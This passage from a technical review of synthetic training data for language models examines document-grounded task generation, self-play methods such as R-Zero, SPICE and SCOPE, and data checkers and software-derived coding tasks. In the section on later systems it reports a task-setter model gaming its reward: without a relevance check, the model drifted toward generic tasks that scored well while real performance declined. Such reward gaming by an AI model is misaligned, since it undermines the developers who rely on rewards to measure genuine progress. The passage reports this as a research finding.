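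Developers can also change the subject mix without documents, as Magpie's developers did to raise their student model's GSM8K score. For SynthQuestions, the fairer comparison is therefore probably between general web pages and no documents, where web pages have an advantage of five to seven points on GSM8K.

Methods in this area often shape the tasks they generate by choosing which documents to use. SynthLLM, the method in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), starts by carefully filtering documents from a pretraining collection. Without deliberate selection, a dataset can end up with few questions on some subjects, as in FineInstructions, where only 0.58% of questions involve mathematics and 0.25% involve code.

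The two sides of the SynthQuestions comparison also used different models to write the questions. The 8B model wrote the questions based on documents, and the 70B model wrote the others. The stronger generator should, if anything, have helped the side without documents, so this difference makes the result more impressive.

The filtering probably worked in the other direction. Zhu and colleagues scored the document-based questions on the same seven criteria, dropped any that met fewer than three, and kept the highest-scoring ones within each topic. They describe no filtering of the questions written without documents. The three-criteria cutoff can't explain much, because less than 1% of the document-based questions fell below it. Choosing the best questions in each topic could matter more, since it improves variety and difficulty.

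Removing the document also removed the imagined user and motive, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. A cleaner test would have the same model imagine a user and motive without a document, and apply the same filters to both sets of tasks. The ablation is good evidence that the whole recipe works, but weaker evidence that the document itself helps.

Training the same model on the 29,000 RealQuestions gave a score of 16.77 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly higher than training on 100,000 synthetic examples. However, developers can keep generating tasks from documents after the supply of good human questions runs out. Training on the full million SynthQuestions examples raised the score to 18.87, but that larger set also drew on more documents, so it is hard to know whether the extra examples or the extra sources were responsible. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) addresses this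 problem by generating more data from a fixed source.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of what a page adds to the answer. They had the same Llama 2 chat model respond to 25,600 instructions twice, once by rewriting the original web passage and once by answering without it. Models trained on the rewritten passages won 90.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and those trained on the direct answers won 87.6%. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, which gives each figure a standard error of about one point, so the difference is probably real.

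Part of that difference may instead come from the instructions, which were all drawn from web passages and in some cases presumably make little sense without them. A model answering directly would have to guess in those cases, which would make its answers worse training data even if the passages contained nothing new. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that the passage had a large effect on the writing in general. On a similarity measure where 1 means that two collections of text look alike, two samples of direct answers scored 0.96, while direct and rewritten answers scored only 0.34.

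Nguyen and colleagues also compared the questions separately from the answers, by having one model answer 12,800 instructions from each of several datasets. Instructions written from web passages produced better student models than those from Self-Instruct or Alpaca. Questions that people had asked ChatGPT did better still, even when matched to the web-based instructions for length. Different models had written the synthetic instructions, so the web passages may not be the only reason for the first result.

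This ranking fits the RealQuestions result but seems to conflict with Magpie's success against WildChat, where questions from a model's own knowledge did better than real ones. But the answers in that comparison also came from different models, so it did not isolate the quality of the questions.

Generating tasks from documents does not guarantee better data. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 examples from each of several datasets, including GenQA, which Gemini wrote without source documents.

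| Dataset | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | GSM8K, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B | GSM8K, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenQA (no documents) | 11.3 | 72.6 | 12.1 | 77.5 |
| MAmmoTH2 (extracted pairs) | 11.4 | 68.0 | 17.0 | 79.4 |
| SynthQuestions (imagined users) | 17.3 | 79.9 | 24.3 | 87.5 |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected. With the 7B student, MAmmoTH2 was no better than GenQA on AlpacaEval 2 and was worse on GSM8K, even though its data came from real pages. SynthQuestions scored well above both at each size, although it did less well on some other benchmarks. The method used to turn a page into a task evidently matters at least as much as having the page.

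### How document-based generation breaks

A model that generates questions from a document can easily write one that can't be answered without that document. Patel and colleagues give the example "What club does Helen like?" from earlier methods. Those methods placed each question after its source document in the training text, so a model could find Helen's club there. Fine-tuning on the same question without the document would train the student model to name a club for a person it has no information about.

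Telling the generator to avoid such questions helps only somewhat. One published SynthQuestions sample came from an advertisement for a home-cleaning company in Connecticut. The question asks for a customized version of the company's basic package and a cost-benefit analysis, but it gives neither the price nor the contents of the package. The advertisement's text breaks off just before the list of services and doesn't give them either, so any specific answer would have to be made up.

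Zhu and colleagues filtered questions using seven criteria, none of which covered whether a question can be answered. The cleaning question is specific, practical and fairly complex, so it could score well. Selecting for hard questions may even favor this kind of mistake, since a request for a detailed analysis looks harder than a question the page answers.

A passage can also be a poor answer to the request it is paired with. In Humpback's diamond example, the request is for the most popular cuts of the Art Deco era. The passage names the round old European cut as the era's favorite, then describes the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts. Its section on the emerald cut does not mention Art Deco and says the cut was standardized in the 1940s. The passage describes diamond cuts well enough, but as an answer to this request it could teach a student that the emerald cut was among the era's most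 popular.

Several methods help keep answers closer to their sources. *SELF-FOVEATE* looks for questions that the text can't answer and has the generator write replacements, using successful questions as examples. The method in *Achieving Human Parity in Content-Grounded Datasets Generation* (2024) shows the generator four pairs of content and examples and has it always choose the most likely next token. Without documents, that setting would make the generator very repetitive, but here the documents provide variety, so a developer can give up randomness for greater accuracy. Automated checks can catch some of the remaining mistakes.

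FineInstructions has the strictest rule, since most of each answer must be copied from the source document. The question can still go wrong when a template fits the page poorly. For example, FineInstructions matched a page about writing medical notes with a long template about documents needed to review an investigation. The resulting question asks, in a way no doctor would, for help with a note that is "healthcare-related" and is for a physician reviewing "the clinical investigation of a medical issue related to patient care." Patel and colleagues acknowledge that complex templates are hard to match and fill.

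Copying also preserves mistakes in the page. Another FineInstructions example came from a mailing list for insulin pump users, where a member had quoted someone else's remarks about diabetes and gum disease to dispute them. The pipeline matched the post to the template about the effects of a condition and used the quoted remarks as the answer. It kept the misspelling "xerosomia", changed the post's "accompied" to "accompined", and did not indicate that the information came from an online argument.

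The medical claim in that post is broadly right, but the same process would also copy a false claim. Comparing the answer with the page would not catch the error, because the two would agree. Rewriting can fix the spelling, and the rewriting model might also correct the facts if its training covered the subject. It might also replace a correct but unfamiliar fact with a common misconception. Nguyen and colleagues warn that web text could make a model less factual and that rewriting carries the same risk. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess SynthQuestions for hallucination, so the higher benchmark scores of models trained on it don't show that its examples are true.

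## Self-play with and without a document collection

Most of the methods described so far generate the whole dataset before the student starts training. The tasks can't adjust to the student, so some will be too hard at first and many will be too easy later. In self-play, one model both sets tasks and learns to solve them by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward for setting tasks that it solves only some of the time, so it has to set harder tasks as it improves.

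Self-play first succeeded in games such as backgammon and Go, where the rules determine who has won. A mathematics problem that a model invents comes without a verified answer, and the model learns little from problems it can already answer reliably. Self-play systems for language models therefore need a source of correct answers, and they differ most in which source they use.

### Answers from a vote or a program

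*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of a base model. The first is prompted to write a new, difficult competition problem, with no examples or source material. The second answers the problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the answers match the pseudo-label, the first copy's reward is $1 - 2|\hat{p} - 0.5|$, minus a penalty if the problem resembles others in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is highest when half of the answers match the pseudo-label.

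After five training steps, the task-setter writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these for 15 steps, earning a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. Then the next round begins.

One round of self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 48.1. The average reached 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 46.5 after the fourth. A 0.6B model peaked after the first round.

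The pseudo-labels also became less accurate. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, and the share of labels that matched GPT-4o's answers fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The questions were getting harder. The solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right, but only 47% of the third round's.

These wrong labels don't explain the timing of the later decline very well. The 4B model was still improving while its label accuracy fell to 63%, whereas the 0.6B model started to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect model collapse, in which a model loses variety by training on its own output. The accuracy figures also depend on the judge. When Gemini was the judge in a second check, only 48.8% of the 4B model's labels were rated correct after three rounds.

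Voting can do even worse in other domains. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to questions about videos, where a program can compute the correct answer. The most common of eight answers was wrong for 56.8% of questions with a 4B model and 48.2% with an 8B model. For 21.3% of the 4B model's questions, all eight answers were the same wrong option, so a filter based on agreement would have kept them.

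In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided voting by using only coding tasks. A single model sets and solves the tasks. As task-setter, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As solver, it has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The system runs each program twice and discards it if it fails or the results differ. The task-setter's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds.

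Absolute Zero's only seed was a program that returns its input unchanged. Like the arithmetic generator discussed earlier, it has exact rules but no real source material. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average on code and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on code. The best competing model of that size, which started from plain Qwen2.5-7B and trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, averaged 48.6 overall. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3B to 13.2 at 14B.

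### A document that only the task-setter sees

Running code gives reliable answers, but only to questions about code. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used documents to cover more subjects. They argue that in self-play without an outside source, factual errors build up as a model trains on its own questions and answers, and the task-setter has no information that the solver lacks.

SPICE also uses one model for both roles, but gives each role different information. The task-setter gets a document and takes the correct answer from it, while the solver gets only the question. This information asymmetry lets the task-setter ask about things the model doesn't yet know and still have an answer to compare with. Each round works as follows:

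1. The system draws a passage of up to 5,992 tokens from a collection of 20,000 documents, half of them on mathematics and half on general subjects.
2. The task-setter chooses between a four-option question and a free-form one, then writes the question and its answer. The prompt asks for a question that needs several steps of reasoning and makes sense without the passage.
3. The solver answers eight times without the passage, and a rule-based checker compares each answer with the one from the document.
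4. The solver earns 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The task-setter's reward depends on how evenly the eight results are split.
5. Training updates the shared model using the rewards from both roles.

If $p$ is the share of correct answers, the variance of the results is $v = p(1 - p)$, which is highest at 0.25, when half are correct. The task-setter's reward is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v - 0.25)^2}{2 \times 0.01}\right)$$

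and a question in the wrong format earns −0.1. With two correct answers out of eight, $p$ is 0.25 and $v$ is 0.1875, which is 0.0625 below the maximum. Squaring that and dividing by 0.02 gives about 0.195, and $e^{-0.195}$ is about 0.82.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Variance | SPICE reward | R-Zero formula | Absolute Zero formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
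| 1 | 0.109 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The R-Zero column applies R-Zero's formula to the share of correct answers, although R-Zero itself uses the share that agree with the vote. Absolute Zero's formula gives the highest reward to questions the solver nearly always gets wrong. That is reasonable when Python supplies the answer, but a question written from a document may be hard only because its reference answer is wrong or the question leaves out something the solver needs.

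SPICE's formula doesn't fully avoid this problem either. Guessing on a four-option question gets two out of eight attempts right on average, which gives the task-setter a reward of 0.82. SPICE counts any correctly formatted question as valid, so the only protection against unanswerable questions is an instruction in the prompt to avoid them.

Liu and colleagues show how the questions generated from one passage about the scale of the solar system changed during training. At step 50, the model generated a question about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage gives. By step 480, it generated one about an alien planet whose moon is as wide as ours, orbits at 374,000 km, and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The solver has to calculate the distance to the star. The ratio of the diameters gives about 149.7 million km, and the closest option is 149.6 million km. The second question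 is much better, though a solver could also pick that option by recognizing it as Earth's distance from the Sun.

Both the task-setter and the solver improved during training. The step-200 solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as later task-setters wrote harder questions. Later solvers raised the success rate on the step-200 task-setter's questions from 55% to 85%.

### How much the documents added

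Liu and colleagues trained four base models with SPICE and ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the same models. They also tried using a stronger model, the 32B chat version of Qwen3, to write questions from the same documents without training it. The scores are averages over seven mathematics and four general reasoning benchmarks. The OctoThinker models are versions of Llama with extra training.

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B task-setter | SPICE |
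|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best on all four models, but self-play without documents accounts for a large part of the improvement. On OctoThinker-8B, R-Zero gained 9.4 points and SPICE gained 11.9. On each of the other three, the better of the two methods without documents achieved between 54% and 67% of SPICE's gain.

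The fixed task-setter had the documents and was a much larger model, yet it did worse than R-Zero and Absolute Zero on both 8B models. Documents evidently don't make up for tasks that don't adapt as the solver improves. On Qwen3-4B, however, the fixed task-setter came within two points of SPICE, so the relative importance of documents and adapting tasks seems to vary by model.

These comparisons change several things at once, so Liu and colleagues also removed the documents from SPICE itself. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. The paper's tables list 44.9 for the full system, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The documents therefore added either 3.2 or 4.2 points, depending on which score is right.

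This ablation is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues barely describe the version without documents or where its correct answers came from. Its average score is the same as Absolute Zero's, which might be a coincidence. However, they also tested SPICE with different reward formulas, and the scores they report for Absolute Zero's formula match the Absolute Zero baseline on all eleven benchmarks, to the first decimal place. Two separate training runs would almost never produce such a match. If they reused the baseline for the document ablation too, the version without documents differed from SPICE in its tasks, reward and training algorithm as well as in its lack of documents.

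A true version of SPICE without documents would use one model for both roles, which Huang and colleagues found works worse than using two separate copies. With one shared model, performance peaked at 47.3 after the first round, and 32.6% of the pseudo-labels were correct after three rounds, compared with 48.8% for separate copies. SPICE's ablation may therefore compare documents with a fairly weak form of ungrounded self-play.

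R-Zero also scored higher in its developers' tests than in Liu and colleagues' runs. The averages below cover the seven mathematics and three general benchmarks that both papers use.

| Method | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | General, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | General, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 50.6 | 33.5 | 54.3 | 38.5 |
| R-Zero, run by Liu and colleagues | 45.0 | 30.6 | 52.3 | 35.5 |
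| R-Zero, run by Huang and colleagues | 49.9 | 31.1 | 53.7 | 34.5 |
| R-Zero, same team, questions on any subject | 49.6 | 31.1 | 54.3 | 35.0 |

By these figures, SPICE's lead in mathematics almost disappears, and on the 8B model it is gone. Its lead in general reasoning remains, at two to four points, even when R-Zero could generate questions on any subject. The two teams' evaluations differed somewhat (their GSM8K scores for the untrained 4B model are 72.6 and 87.8), so differences of a point mean little. The pattern is still plausible, because a model can work out a lot of mathematics for itself but can't derive facts about biology or history that it never learned.

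The choice of documents also matters. With only the general documents, SPICE averaged 41.7 on Qwen3-4B, just one point above the version without documents. With only the mathematics documents, it averaged 43.2. It scored higher in mathematics than with the full mixture (53.4 compared with 50.6) but lower in general reasoning (29.8 compared with 35.0).

### Later systems

Researchers have continued to develop both approaches. *G-Zero* (2026) extends zero-data self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the task-setter and solver. Other systems apply the hidden-document idea to new kinds of tasks. Two of these, Search Self-play and SCOPE, report large gains, but neither includes a comparison with self-play that lacks source material. Their results therefore support SPICE's design but do not confirm the size of its advantage.

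In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine. The task-setter starts with a known answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that leads to it. The same model then tries to answer the question using the pages the task-setter found. If it fails, the system discards the question. Otherwise, the model has to answer it again by doing its own searches.

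This check can still let through a question that depends on those particular pages. A task-setter that has found five biographies could generate the question "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which has a clear answer among those five people but not on the web as a whole. Lu and colleagues therefore mix four unrelated pages into the check.

Search Self-play raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B's chat version on seven question-answering benchmarks from 41.5 to 49.5. Training only the solver, with a fixed task-setter, raised it to 44.2. Removing the check that the pages supported the answer lowered the score on general questions from 60.0 to 49.5, and on questions that combine several facts from 41.6 to 36.7. The task-setter could search in every version, so access to real pages was not enough without the check. Models that had already trained heavily on search gained only about two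 points.

Search Self-play takes its starting answers from public training sets, so it still relies on some human-curated data. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses no human-written training questions or annotated answers, and its task-setter builds questions through search. *SearchMaster* (2026) argues that a solver's success rate is a crude measure of difficulty because it doesn't show whether a question needed more than a shallow lookup.

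*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden documents for tasks with no single correct answer, such as planning and long-form writing. The task-setter writes a task from a Wikipedia article. A frozen copy of the original model uses the article to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. The solver gets only the task and a search tool, and the frozen copy grades its response against the rubric.

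| Model | Before training | Training on about 9,000 curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

These are averages over eight open-ended benchmarks. Part of the improvement came from learning to use the search tool, which the models did in the first of three rounds. Qwen3-8B still gained 3.4 of its 5.4 points in the last two rounds, but it gained only 0.8 points in those rounds when the task-setter was frozen after the first.

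*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that task-setters, solvers and judges can adapt to one another while performance on independent measures stalls or declines. Kwan and colleagues saw this happen when they removed a check that each task was relevant to its article and that it named things the solver could find. The task-setter drifted toward generic tasks that had little to do with the article but still produced middling scores, which earned it a high reward. After three rounds, Qwen3-8B scored 37.4, slightly below its starting score, even though every prompt to the task-setter still contained a real article.

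The rubrics also had to stay close to the article. When Kwan and colleagues had a 4B model write them instead of an 8B one, the average fell by 2.8 points, while changing the grading model's size changed it by at most 0.7. The 4B model often left out facts specific to the article, so any response on the right topic could pass. The 8B model's rubrics required particular dates, dollar amounts and names.

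## Checking generated examples against sources, tests and tools

Developers can bring real information into a dataset after generation as well as before it. They generate many examples, then discard those that fail a check against a source document, a test suite or working software. For example, they can use a rubric that specifies a particular date to discard responses with the wrong date, no matter who wrote the task. Some checks use no outside information, and each kind misses certain mistakes.

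| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Code that crashes or gives wrong results on the tested inputs | Faults on other inputs |
| Exact answer | A wrong final answer | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, or a wrong reference answer |
| Majority vote | Occasional slips | Mistakes the model makes most of the time |
| Reward model | Unhelpful or badly written responses | Well-written false claims |
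| Judge model | Many faults that written instructions can describe | Misconceptions it shares with the generator |
| Comparison with the source | Claims the passage contradicts or doesn't support | Errors in the passage itself |

A function that finds the median of a list could pass every test that uses a list of odd length and still fail on lists of even length. Checking only the final answer can also miss errors. In the earlier problem about primes below 20, a response that counts 9 as prime and omits 2 and 7 still gets 77, so it earns the full reward. Both checks can also reject correct work, for example when a program doesn't recognize "1/2" as 0.5.

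Majority voting adds no outside information, which is why it failed on many of Tempo-Zero's video questions. Absolute Zero avoided this problem by running programs to get its answers.

Reward models and judge models can assess advice, essays and other work with no single right answer. A judge model is usually a chat model with written grading instructions. Unless the prompt includes a source, both rely on what they learned in training. A judge that has the source can reject unsupported claims, but it may also reject true statements that the source omits.

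### How a checker's errors change the data

A generator can produce correct answers without reliably identifying them. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of a matrix, which describe how it stretches space. When the model kept 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate it rated most likely was within 1% for only 19.2% of matrices.

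How much an outside checker helps depends on two rates. Suppose a share $p$ of the generated examples is wrong, and the checker keeps a share $\phi$ of the correct examples and a share $\psi$ of the wrong ones. The share of correct examples in the filtered dataset is then

$$\frac{(1-p)\phi}{(1-p)\phi + p\psi}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 generated examples.

| Wrong before checking | Correct examples kept | Wrong examples kept | Correct after checking |
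|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 540 of 600 (90%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 87% |
| 800 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 53% |
| 800 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 75% |
| 800 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 20% |

The first two rows use the same checker, but nearly half of the filtered data is wrong when the generator is poor. A stricter checker gives cleaner data but discards 80 correct examples. If those are mostly the harder examples, the dataset also becomes easier. The checker in the last row keeps correct and wrong examples at the same rate, so it only makes the dataset smaller.

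Feng and colleagues prove a sharper result for a simple classifier that chooses between two labels and has unlimited data. The student becomes as accurate as possible if $p$ is below a breakdown point, $p_* = 1/(1+\psi/\phi)$, and learns the exact opposite of the truth above it. At the breakdown point, half of the kept labels are wrong. For the checker in the first two rows, $p_*$ is about 0.82, so a generator that is wrong 80% of the time is only just good enough.

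Results on real tasks are less all-or-nothing. In the eigenvalue experiment, training on 10 million unchecked answers produced a worse model than the generator, despite using 50 times as many examples, which Feng and colleagues call model collapse. Keeping only answers within 1% of the truth nearly doubled the accuracy. They also tried imperfect checkers that kept every correct answer and some wrong ones. The new model overtook the generator at a $p_*$ of about 0.65, when the checker still accepted a little over half of the wrong answers.

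More data did not always help when the checker was weak. In one simulation, a student model trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than student models trained on more.

In the same paper, Feng and colleagues tested checking on news summaries, which have no exact answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. A new copy of Llama 2 trained on the eighth of the generated summaries closest to the professional ones was better than a model trained on all the professional summaries. But this method needs a professional summary for every article, so it shows what good selection can achieve but doesn't remove the need for human work.

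Selection by a fine-tuned Llama 3 worked about as well as random selection, even though that model wrote better summaries than Llama 2. Selection by Llama 2 itself worked better and produced a student that outperformed the generator. A model that writes better summaries is evidently not always better at checking another model's text. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn, and that the additional articles also helped. Those articles were real and mostly absent from the generator's fine-tuning data, so the gain did not come from the model's own text alone.

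### Judging an answer against its source

Many synthetic datasets don't record which source passage each example came from. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether keeping that record improves filtering. Its source check breaks a response into claims and has a judge model compare them with the original passage. A separate quality check scores helpfulness and similar traits without using the passage.

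They first compared checks on 3,507 examples from FaithDial, a dataset of conversational replies labeled for whether they are faithful to their source. The F1 score combines the share of faithful replies that a check keeps with the share of kept replies that are faithful.

| Check | F1, 14B judge | F1, 27B judge | F1, 35B judge | Faithful replies kept, 35B | Kept replies that are faithful, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
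| Original passage | 0.494 | 0.594 | 0.614 | 64% | 59% |
| Passage found by search | 0.514 | 0.573 | 0.590 | 62% | 57% |
| One overall judgment | 0.489 | 0.569 | 0.599 | 80% | 48% |
| Quality score only | 0.291 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 14% | 27% |

Judging replies against the source clearly works better for this purpose than a general quality score. With the largest judge, the quality score rejected 86% of the faithful replies, presumably because an accurate reply can still be dull or incomplete. Having the exact passage helped much less than having a relevant one, and it did not help at all with the smallest judge. Even after the best check in the table, about two fifths of the remaining replies were unfaithful.

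How the judge assessed a reply mattered more. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues used CheckEval, an existing method that turns the assessment into a checklist, the 27B judge scored 0.686 with the original passage and 0.662 with a passage found by search. CheckEval used a lower passing threshold, which may explain part of its lead over their own check.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then generated question-answer pairs from 1,500 passages, split equally among commercial contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. Qwen3 models of three sizes each produced about 8,000 pairs. The researchers planted faults, such as a contradiction of the source or a badly written instruction, in about 20% of the examples.

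The two checks rejected mostly different examples. With the 8B generator and the 35B judge, 8.5% of examples failed only the source check, 36.6% failed only the quality check, and 17.8% failed both. Together, the checks caught 90% of the planted contradictions but only 28% of the bad instructions. Comparing an answer with its passage does little to show whether anyone would ask the question.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to repair rejected examples, which most pipelines discard. If an answer failed the source check, the system regenerated it at different temperatures, with stricter instructions to use only the passage, or with a new question. If an example failed the quality check, the judge model identified its weakest trait and a model rewrote the answer once. Every repaired example had to pass the check it had failed, and those that had failed the source check also had to pass the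 quality check.

Repair increased the number of accepted examples across the three generators by 42%, from 14,047 to 19,940. With the 8B generator and the 14B judge, the pipeline accepted 88.5% of examples with repair and 72.2% when it only retried, up to five times.

The paper also reports that the repair pipeline caught 89.3% of planted faults with that generator, while retrying caught 48.7%. These figures seem to measure different things. Rejecting 89.3% of the planted faults would remove nearly 18% of the dataset, but the repair pipeline rejected only 11.5% in the end. Its figure must include faulty examples that were rejected at first and accepted after repair, whereas the retry figure is consistent with counting only final rejections. The results are therefore good evidence that the repair pipeline has a larger yield, but not that it catches more faults.

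The additional examples also did little to improve the student, a 4B Qwen3 model tested on 1,400 held-out instructions. With data from the 8B generator, its ROUGE-L score was 0.573 without filtering, 0.576 with both checks, and 0.559 with repair. With the 1.7B generator, both checks raised the score from 0.523 to 0.539, and adding repair left it at 0.538. These training sets all had about 3,000 examples, so the comparison did not measure the main advantage of repair, which is that it produces more examples from the same passages.

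### Software projects that supply the whole task

A software project can supply every part of a task, including the grader. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found such tasks among pull requests, which are proposed code changes. The first of its two filters kept accepted changes that came with a reported issue and a changed test.

The second filter ran the code. For each candidate, Jimenez and colleagues restored the project to its state before the change, added the new tests and ran them. Then they applied the developer's fix and ran the tests again. They kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This confirms that the problem exists, that the tests detect it and that at least one solution works.

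| Project | Pull requests | After the first filter | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| scikit-learn | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| Flask | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |
| All 12 projects | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

Installation and runtime errors generally removed about half of the candidates at the second stage. Others were removed because no test went from failing to passing, or because their tests called a function by a name that the real fix had introduced. A solver couldn't know that name from the issue, so a correct solution would fail.

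The surviving tests still vary in how much they check. Only 40% of tasks have two or more tests that the fix turned from failing to passing, so in most tasks only one test checks whether the reported problem is gone. A typical task also runs 51 tests of existing features to confirm that a solution hasn't broken them.

Jimenez and colleagues collected far more training data, 19,000 issues and their fixes from 37 other projects, by dropping the requirement for changed tests. A model can learn to copy those fixes, but without tests there is no reliable way to grade a different solution.

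### Adding bugs to working code

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the order of work. SWE-bench's developers found tasks first and then tried to build an environment for each one. SWE-smith sets up a working project first and then breaks it in many ways:

1. A coding agent installs the project and runs its tests. A person checks the installation, and the project stays only if more than 80% of the tests pass.
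2. A model or a program creates candidate bugs.
3. The system runs the tests on each broken version and keeps bugs that make at least one passing test fail.
4. A model writes a bug report from the code change, one failing test and the test output.

The original code is a known solution, and the project's own tests are used for grading. The task is synthetic, since nobody reported the bug. The process produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for about $1,360 and 20 hours of human work.

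Yang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 8,686 of the tasks. It succeeded in 36% of its attempts, and they kept 5,016 of the successful ones, at most three per task. Fine-tuning on these raised Qwen2.5-Coder 32B from 6.8% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers used real tests twice, first to accept the bugs and then to accept Claude's fixes.

They also compared ways of making bugs by training a 7B student on 507 successful fixes of each kind.

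| Source of the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model undoes a real past change | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
| A program alters the code | 40.2% | 0.00¢ | 8.6% |
| A model adds a bug on request | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |

The first three scores are within the margin of error of one another. Bugs based on the project's real history had little or no advantage over accidental errors in a model's rewrite, or over random changes such as deleting a condition. Deliberately added bugs passed the check most often but made the worst training data. The check confirms that a bug affects the program but doesn't measure whether fixing it teaches anything useful.

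The source of the bug report made little difference either. In a separate experiment, a student trained with model-written reports scored 7.7%, compared with 7.8% for one trained with the original human-written reports. Giving the teacher a failing test instead of a report produced more successful fixes but a slightly lower student score, 7.3%. This student had less practice at reproducing bugs and tried to do so on only 127 of 500 benchmark tasks, compared with 379 for the student trained with model-written reports.

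Comparisons of SWE-smith with SWE-Gym, a dataset of 2,400 tasks from real issues, have given conflicting results. A 32B model that Yang and colleagues trained on 500 successful SWE-smith attempts scored 28.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The published SWE-Gym model, trained on 491 attempts, scored 20.6%, but it used different agent software. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) applied the same training procedure to both datasets, and training on SWE-smith gave slightly worse results even though it has many more tasks.

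That paper concludes that real data is inherently more effective, but a slight difference is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the datasets also cover different projects. Training on the paper's own collection of real tasks raised a Qwen3 model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%, well above SWE-smith's result, though the student was also a newer model.

### Checking the final state of a business system

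Office tasks rarely come with unit tests, but many change a database that a program can inspect. The software company ServiceNow uses such inspection in *AutoSynthData* (2026), a pipeline for training agents to operate business systems. The pipeline looks for tasks that the student model fails but a stronger teacher completes, and uses the difference to decide which ability to teach. It then generates new tasks that need that ability, runs them in a simulated business environment, and keeps only those that pass its checks.

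Each task needs a grader that rejects wrong results and accepts every valid way of reaching the right one. For EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark with a simulated environment, experts wrote the graders as database queries that inspect the final state, so the order of the agent's actions doesn't affect the grade. For a request to reassign a support ticket, a query might confirm the new owner and check that no other ticket changed.

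ServiceNow fine-tuned the 26B version of Google's Gemma 4 on 2,000 of these verified examples. Average success rose from 20.45% to 27.65% on tasks that involve several business systems, and from 18.77% to 27.18% on IT support tasks. But the pipeline targeted weaknesses found on the same tasks that were used to measure the improvement. ServiceNow also used this benchmark to choose the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) to report.

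The public version of the benchmark, which ServiceNow used, has 88 tasks in the first group and 103 in the second. The gains therefore amount to about six and nine more tasks solved on average, and part of each gain could come from choosing the checkpoint on those same tasks. Checking each training example removes bad tasks, but it doesn't replace a separate test set. The results are evidence of improvement within one environment, and ServiceNow limits its claims to that environment.

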